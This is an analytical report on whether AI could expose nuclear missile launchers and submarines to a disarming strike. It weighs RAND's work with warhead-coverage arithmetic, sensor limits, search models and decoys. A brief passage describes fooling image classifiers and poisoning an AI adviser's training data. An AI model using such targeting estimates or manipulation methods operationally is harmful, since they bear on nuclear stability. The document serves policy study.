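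The "Alarmists" expected AI to make existing nuclear forces vulnerable, or at least to make a rival believe they were. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack first or build more weapons. Some Alarmists had worked on earlier military algorithms and distrusted them.

The "Subversionists" focused mainly on how easily an opponent can fool an AI. They thought a state that trusted its ability to hide launchers from the software would feel safer, but a state that believed it could fool an enemy's warning system might think it could get away with a first strike.

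The same disagreements arose over the report's other case, an AI that advises leaders on escalation but controls no weapons. Geist and Lohn thought such an adviser was plausible by 2040 and recognized that a proven one could reduce human error. But they worried that leaders would trust it too early, or that an opponent would corrupt its training data or feed it misleading information.

### How flight time limits an attack

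Geist and Lohn used a RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers for the tracking case. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the radius within which each weapon destroys its target. The model is unpublished, so outside readers have only the results.

Even if the sensors and software work perfectly and the attacker knows exactly where a launcher is at the moment of firing, the launcher keeps driving while the weapon is in the air. By the time the weapon arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is the launcher's speed multiplied by the weapon's flight time. Unless the weapon can correct its course, the attacker has to cover the entire circle with explosions.

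A simple calculation, separate from RAND's model, shows how much the flight time matters. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 6.7 km after ten minutes, a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After three minutes, the circle has a radius of only 2 km and an area of about 13 square kilometres, roughly one-eleventh as large, because the area grows with the square of the time. In practice, a heavy vehicle has to follow roads, which reduces both areas.

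RAND's results show the same pattern. Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, can carry the 475-kiloton W88 warhead or the 100-kiloton W76. If the missile took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three W88s or five W76s to cover one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could cover the same launcher. If the weapons were only a few minutes away, even conventional ones might be enough, and a government's threat to use those would be much more believable.

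The figures are sensitive to the launcher's assumed speed. Three equal circles can cover a larger one only if its radius is at most about 15 per cent greater than theirs. RAND's chart stops at a destructive radius of 5 km, so three W88s could cover the whole area a launcher might have reached only if it had moved at most about 5.8 km. That is less than the 6.7 km in the illustration, which suggests that Alkire and Powers assumed a slower launcher or restricted where it could go.

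Even by RAND's figures, destroying 100 launchers would take 300 W88s, and the attacker would have to locate all 100 at nearly the same time. AI could help locate them and shorten the delay between sighting a launcher and firing at it, but it cannot make a ballistic missile fly much faster. To use far fewer warheads, the attacker would need weapons that could find the launcher in the last moments of flight, which Geist and Lohn thought would require extremely sophisticated guidance.

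None of these figures apply to submarines, which Geist and Lohn mention only in passing. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a short article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lohn and Geist (2018) name submarines alongside missiles as forces that governments may come to see as vulnerable, but they do not explain how AI would find a submarine.

### Why a system that nearly works could be dangerous

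Geist and Lohn's central claim is that a tracking system can cause harm even if it doesn't work. A system that is nearly effective, or that a rival only believes is effective, might be more dangerous than one that works. The rival cannot test the system, so it has to allow for the possibility that the system works. It may respond by building more missiles or putting them on higher alert. In a crisis, it may fire its missiles before it loses them, which it can still do because the system is imperfect.

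Blackett had argued that an attacker's uncertainty prevents a first strike, and this still applies to the state that owns the tracking system. If its engineers know that the software misses one launcher in ten, its leaders have a strong reason to hold back. Wohlstetter's reply also applies, because the other side does not know the miss rate. Its estimate of p, the probability in the gun-duel inequality that the opponent will strike first, can rise even when the opponent does not intend to strike.

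A higher p does not by itself make striking first sensible, because if the opponent has submarines that would survive, the damage from its retaliation, R, remains enormous. A more likely response is to adopt launch under attack, which means firing the missiles on warning of an incoming strike, before it can destroy them. This leaves little time to recognise a false alarm. The workshop participants expected the risk to be greatest just after a new capability appeared, while errors were common and nobody yet understood its limits.

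The report's main examples are Russian. In November 2015 Russian television briefly showed a slide describing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with an enormous thermonuclear warhead. Most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The drone would cross the ocean and avoid American defences without human guidance, because radio communication under water is difficult. Geist and Lohn interpret it as an attempt to use AI to guarantee retaliation, while Western observers saw something closer to a doomsday weapon.

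Russia was also developing Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with several warheads, although it had once planned to replace such missiles with mobile ones. Geist and Lohn attribute the change to Russian fears that the United States could find the mobile launchers. They conclude that Russia now meant to launch during an attack rather than after it, though it also planned a defence system to help the silos survive.

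Both weapons support the claim that a government may change its forces because it fears being disarmed. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Status-6 was also a response to American missile defences, and Russian planners had reason to worry about American targeting before anyone applied recent AI to it.

### Deception and distance

At the San Francisco workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In such a system, one neural network learns to produce more realistic fakes by competing against another that tries to detect them. This group thought most machine-learning systems are inherently open to manipulation, so a state could use similar methods to hide its launchers.

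Researchers had already shown that they could make a program assign any label they chose to an image by making changes too small for people to notice, sometimes without access to the program. Lohn and Geist give the more practical example of repainting a vehicle before it is photographed. Decoys would also use up the attacker's warheads. By RAND's figures, each false launcher that the software misidentified as real would take another three W88s.

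A state with mobile launchers is reassured by deception only if it is confident that the deception works, and camouflage is hard to test against a rival's secret software. Paint that fools a camera may do nothing against radio intercepts. Participants in the Arlington workshop reached no consensus on deception and suggested attacking the sensors and communications links instead. But blinding a rival's sensors during a crisis could look like the start of a war.

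Geist and Lohn base their proposal on the flight times. Weapons deployed close to the launchers would be the most effective, but deploying them there would also cause the most alarm. The attacker would have only minutes to use them, and the defender might fire its missiles before losing them. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors would check for missiles and the vehicles that carry them, which is easier than checking what a rival's software can do.

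The report does not specify a distance, but a subsonic cruise missile covers about 15 km a minute, so it would have to start within about 45 km of a launcher to arrive in three minutes. Keeping it about 150 km away would restore the ten-minute flight. Russia and China can already get much of this protection by operating their launchers deep inland. A small nuclear state has less room and would gain more from an agreement, but its launchers are the ones the United States most wants to be able to destroy.

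## What has been learned since 2018 about finding launchers and submarines

Geist and Lohn said little about submarines, but most of the detailed public research since their report is about submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that other analysts expect to expose missile submarines. He found that only one, using AI to process sounds picked up by underwater microphones, would improve detection. He called the gain evolutionary and thought missile submarines were highly unlikely to come under threat in the coming decades.

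Earlier in the year, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) had raised a more alarming possibility in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030, the field would have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the US Navy had deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines. They offered this as an illustration, not a forecast.

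The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Sanchez assessed known technologies, while Pruet and colleagues considered what could happen if AI speeds up research itself. Evidence about today's sensors is directly relevant to Sanchez's conclusion but only weakly relevant to the OpenAI scenario.

### Mobile launchers

In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" that accurate weapons and better remote sensing were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, later warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and large-scale data analysis might expose both mobile missiles and submarines.

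Radar satellites are central to the argument about launchers. A synthetic aperture radar sends pulses towards the ground and combines the echoes it collects along its path into a detailed image. Unlike a camera, it works at night and through cloud. But a satellite in low orbit moves at about seven kilometres a second, so it crosses a region 1,000 km wide in under two and a half minutes, and nobody sees the region again until another satellite arrives. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that existing satellites of all kinds can together revisit most parts of the ocean at least every few hours, and he expects the gaps to shrink.

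Shorter gaps between observations, like shorter missile flight times, give a mobile launcher less time to move. Cutting the gap from two hours to ten minutes shrinks the area the launcher could have reached by a factor of 144. No comparable trend helps those searching for submarines.

Analysts or software still have to recognise the launcher in the image. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among ten million similar objects, mostly lorries, and software detects 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 0.1 per cent of the other objects for launchers. It finds 99 launchers and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. RAND calculated three W88 warheads per launcher, so attacking every alarm would take about 30,000 warheads.

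A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and analysts act only on objects that both sensors flag, this leaves 98 launchers and about ten false alarms. AI has most to offer here, because combining many streams of images and radio intercepts quickly is a data-processing problem. American forces already use it to combine intelligence and rank targets. They did so in the 2026 war on Iran, in which they struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Its use there is evidence that the software works at scale, but not of how well it finds launchers whose crews have prepared for years to hide them.

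Decoys can make different sensors wrong at the same time, since a dummy with the right shape, a metal skin and a heater can fool a camera, a radar and an infrared sensor together. The searcher also has limited time. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) accepted that machine learning could help states locate launchers and submarines, but pointed out that a disarming strike needs the information in real time.

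### Listening for submarines

Radar and light penetrate seawater poorly, so navies search mainly with sound. Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher's position. Its range depends on how much noise the submarine makes, how much background noise there is and how the water carries sound.

A Chinese naval study summarised by Stefanick estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. A ship towing a line of microphones would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. A large array on the seabed would detect them at 5 to 63 km and 50 to 90 km respectively. Modern submarines can be so quiet that they fail to detect each other, as when a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic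 in 2009.

AI can improve how sonar systems classify the sounds they receive. A sonar system makes thousands or even millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint pattern is a submarine or noise. Making it sensitive enough to miss fewer submarines also produces more false alarms. Better pattern recognition eases that trade-off, which is why Sanchez singles out passive sonar. The US Navy tested AI-powered sonar during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise, according to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026).

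But the software can only work with the signal that reaches the microphone. The ocean distorts sound on the way, and background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. Stefanick adds that when false alarms are too dense, a program that links detections into tracks can fail even with unlimited computing power.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect it, so it can steer clear. The sonar's range can also be short, typically 3.5 to 5 km for one type in the Yellow Sea. A navy can put the transmitter in one place and silent receivers elsewhere, but this is far easier near its own coast than in an enemy's waters.

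### Magnetism, wakes and neutrinos

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion at about one kilometre. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) reports that researchers expect some quantum sensors to reach six kilometres. That would take a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity, and sonar would still reach further. Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* concludes that quantum sensors do not address the limits that matter. The sensors may be more useful in fixed barriers. *Quantifying the advantage of vector over scalar magnetic sensor networks* (2025) considers lines of them on the seabed, where their small size and low power consumption would reduce costs.

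Submarines also leave a wake of turbulence and altered temperature, which can reach the surface and show up on radar. American and Soviet scientists studied this intensively from the 1970s. The signal fades quickly when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol are usually both. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could track them reliably. Cloud also hinders detection by lasers fired from orbit, and it covers 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait.

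Neutrino detection is the clearest example of a limit that better software cannot remove. A submarine's reactor constantly emits neutrinos, which pass through steel and seawater, but very few of them interact with a detector. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, modelled a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar, with a submarine passing about three kilometres away at 18 knots. The detector would register an average of 1.6 particles from the submarine and 0.1 from other sources. If two particles trigger an alarm, it would catch about half of such passages. A slower submarine would produce fewer detections because its reactor would run at lower power. Covering the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to the same standard would take about 133 detectors.

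### Drones and the size of the ocean

Underwater drones could in principle follow a submarine from port, as American crews did in the Cold War. AI can help them avoid obstacles and make decisions on their own. It helps much less with their batteries or with communication, because radio hardly travels through seawater and a loud acoustic signal reveals the sender. Stefanick calculated that if drones could signal to each other over 10 km, a relay able to follow a submarine anywhere in ten million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones. The US programme has struggled on a much smaller scale. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Orca, a very large drone built by Boeing, was about five years late.

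Stefanick also estimated how long a search by crewed submarines would take. In his scenario, ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in three million square kilometres of protected sea. His assumptions favour the hunters. Each target's location is known to within a fifth of the area, and the hunters detect everything within 10 km, never have a false alarm and meet no opposition. Two hunters search each fifth, moving at 10 km/h. If the targets stay still, the hunters find all five in 63 days. If the targets move, they can enter water that the hunters have already searched, and the hunters need about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding each one.

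American missile submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. On the same generous assumptions, ten hunters searching 20 million square kilometres would need more than three years to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how far AI would have to extend detection range. Search time is inversely proportional to that range, so software that doubled it would cut the search from 180 days to 90. Cutting the search to a week would require a range of about 250 km, nearly three times the best figure in the Chinese study for a large seabed array listening to a fast submarine. A hunter could avoid the search by waiting outside the port, but the defender can most easily concentrate its own sensors there.

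### Finding all of them at once

A disarming strike has to find nearly everything, because one missed submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each of 12 submarines, and each result is independent of the others, its chance of locating all 12 is 0.95 to the 12th power, or 54 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a 99.6 per cent chance of locating each one. If leaders are as cautious as Bundy thought, even a 95 per cent chance of locating all 12 would not tempt them to strike.

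The calculation depends heavily on the chances of finding each submarine being independent, and a single breakthrough that worked against the whole fleet would end that independence. Suppose all 12 submarines have the same design flaw, and a new sensor has a 95 per cent chance of exploiting it. The chance of finding any one submarine is still 95 per cent, but the attacker now has a 95 per cent chance of finding all 12 and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Stealing the fleet's patrol orders would have a similar effect. An attacker who could test the method quietly in peacetime might also learn whether it worked, which would remove much of the uncertainty that Blackett relied on.

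This is the most serious form of the OpenAI scenario. The defender could repair a shared flaw after discovering it, but perhaps not quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could change the position of a state that now relies on retaliation. A lead matters because the defender may not know what it needs to fix.

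An attacker could also succeed without finding every launcher and submarine. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction in Foreign Affairs in 2025, discussed two other routes with Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI might help disable the networks that carry launch orders, or improve missile defences enough to stop the weapons that survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, notes that the Cold War powers saw missile defence as a threat to mutual deterrence for this reason. Both routes correspond to hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. Lalwani and Winter-Levy nevertheless think that physics and countermeasures severely limit what AI can do for targeting.

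### Whether hiders gain as much as seekers

Some forecasters expect submarines to become easier to find. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, judged it at least likely, in most circumstances, that the seas would become transparent by the 2050s, according to *See-through seas*. Asia Times cites a forecast that this could happen in the mid-2030s, and describes Chinese articles in which a layered sensor network cuts the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would require many kinds of linked sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

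Even if the 5 per cent figure were right, an attacker could not count on destroying a whole fleet. Each submarine would have a 5 per cent chance of surviving, as in the example above, so the chance that at least one of 12 survives would be 46 per cent.

Geist has moved towards the view that AI helps the hider. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his later argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", which makes deception more effective and lets nuclear deterrence hold. A Russian design bureau has advertised a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 km. It is not known whether the drone works as advertised, but the principle is sound, because a recording of a real submarine makes a plausible decoy. This is especially true in shallow water, which strips out the high frequencies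 that would help a listener tell the decoy from a real submarine.

Stefanick's case for the hider rests mainly on geography. Sensors, drones and mines are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters, so a new technology will usually protect a nearby fleet before it threatens a remote one. A search that lasts months also gives the defender time to find the hunter. This argument is strong for Russia and China, which keep their submarines close to home. American submarines depend more on quietness and the size of the ocean, so a sensor that worked across whole oceans would threaten them more than better coastal defences would help them.

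Launchers are harder to hide than submarines. Decoys can help protect them too, but a small country has little space in which to hide them. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that AI could further weaken deterrence if a dominant power used it against a weaker one, or strengthen deterrence if the weaker power used it to improve its own forces.

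### How the nuclear states have responded

The United States is replacing its Ohio-class submarines with the quieter Columbia class, which has been the Navy's top priority since 2013, before the recent advances in AI. Washington also keeps the option of launch under attack, although a land-based missile takes only 30 to 35 minutes to arrive. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) attributes this option to the danger to leaders and communications, and finds it extremely difficult to imagine an attack destroying a large fraction of American nuclear forces.

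China has been making its missile submarines quieter and building sensor networks in the seas around them. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer system from the seabed to space, intended to extend across several seas and challenge American and allied submarines. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during a joint anti-submarine exercise. Chinese state media had already announced a national underwater network, costing more than two billion renminbi, in May 2017. Stefanick argues that such networks help China protect its own missile submarines from American attack submarines, a danger that long predates modern AI.

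Russia is replacing its Cold War missile submarines with the Borei class, which may be nearly as quiet as American submarines, and has been installing seabed sensors in the Arctic. It has also developed Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) gives two reasons for the weapon: its value as a hedge against future missile defences and its psychological effect. The paper adds that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate.

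These accounts attribute the changes to ageing submarines, American attack submarines and missile defence, and none identifies AI tracking as the cause. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because governments say little about such decisions. Boulanin and colleagues found few details in official sources about how nuclear states see AI's role in their forces. Like Geist and Lohn, they warned that fear of a rival's AI could itself be destabilising. Horowitz and colleagues expected governments with that fear to be the most willing to accept risky automation in their own nuclear forces.
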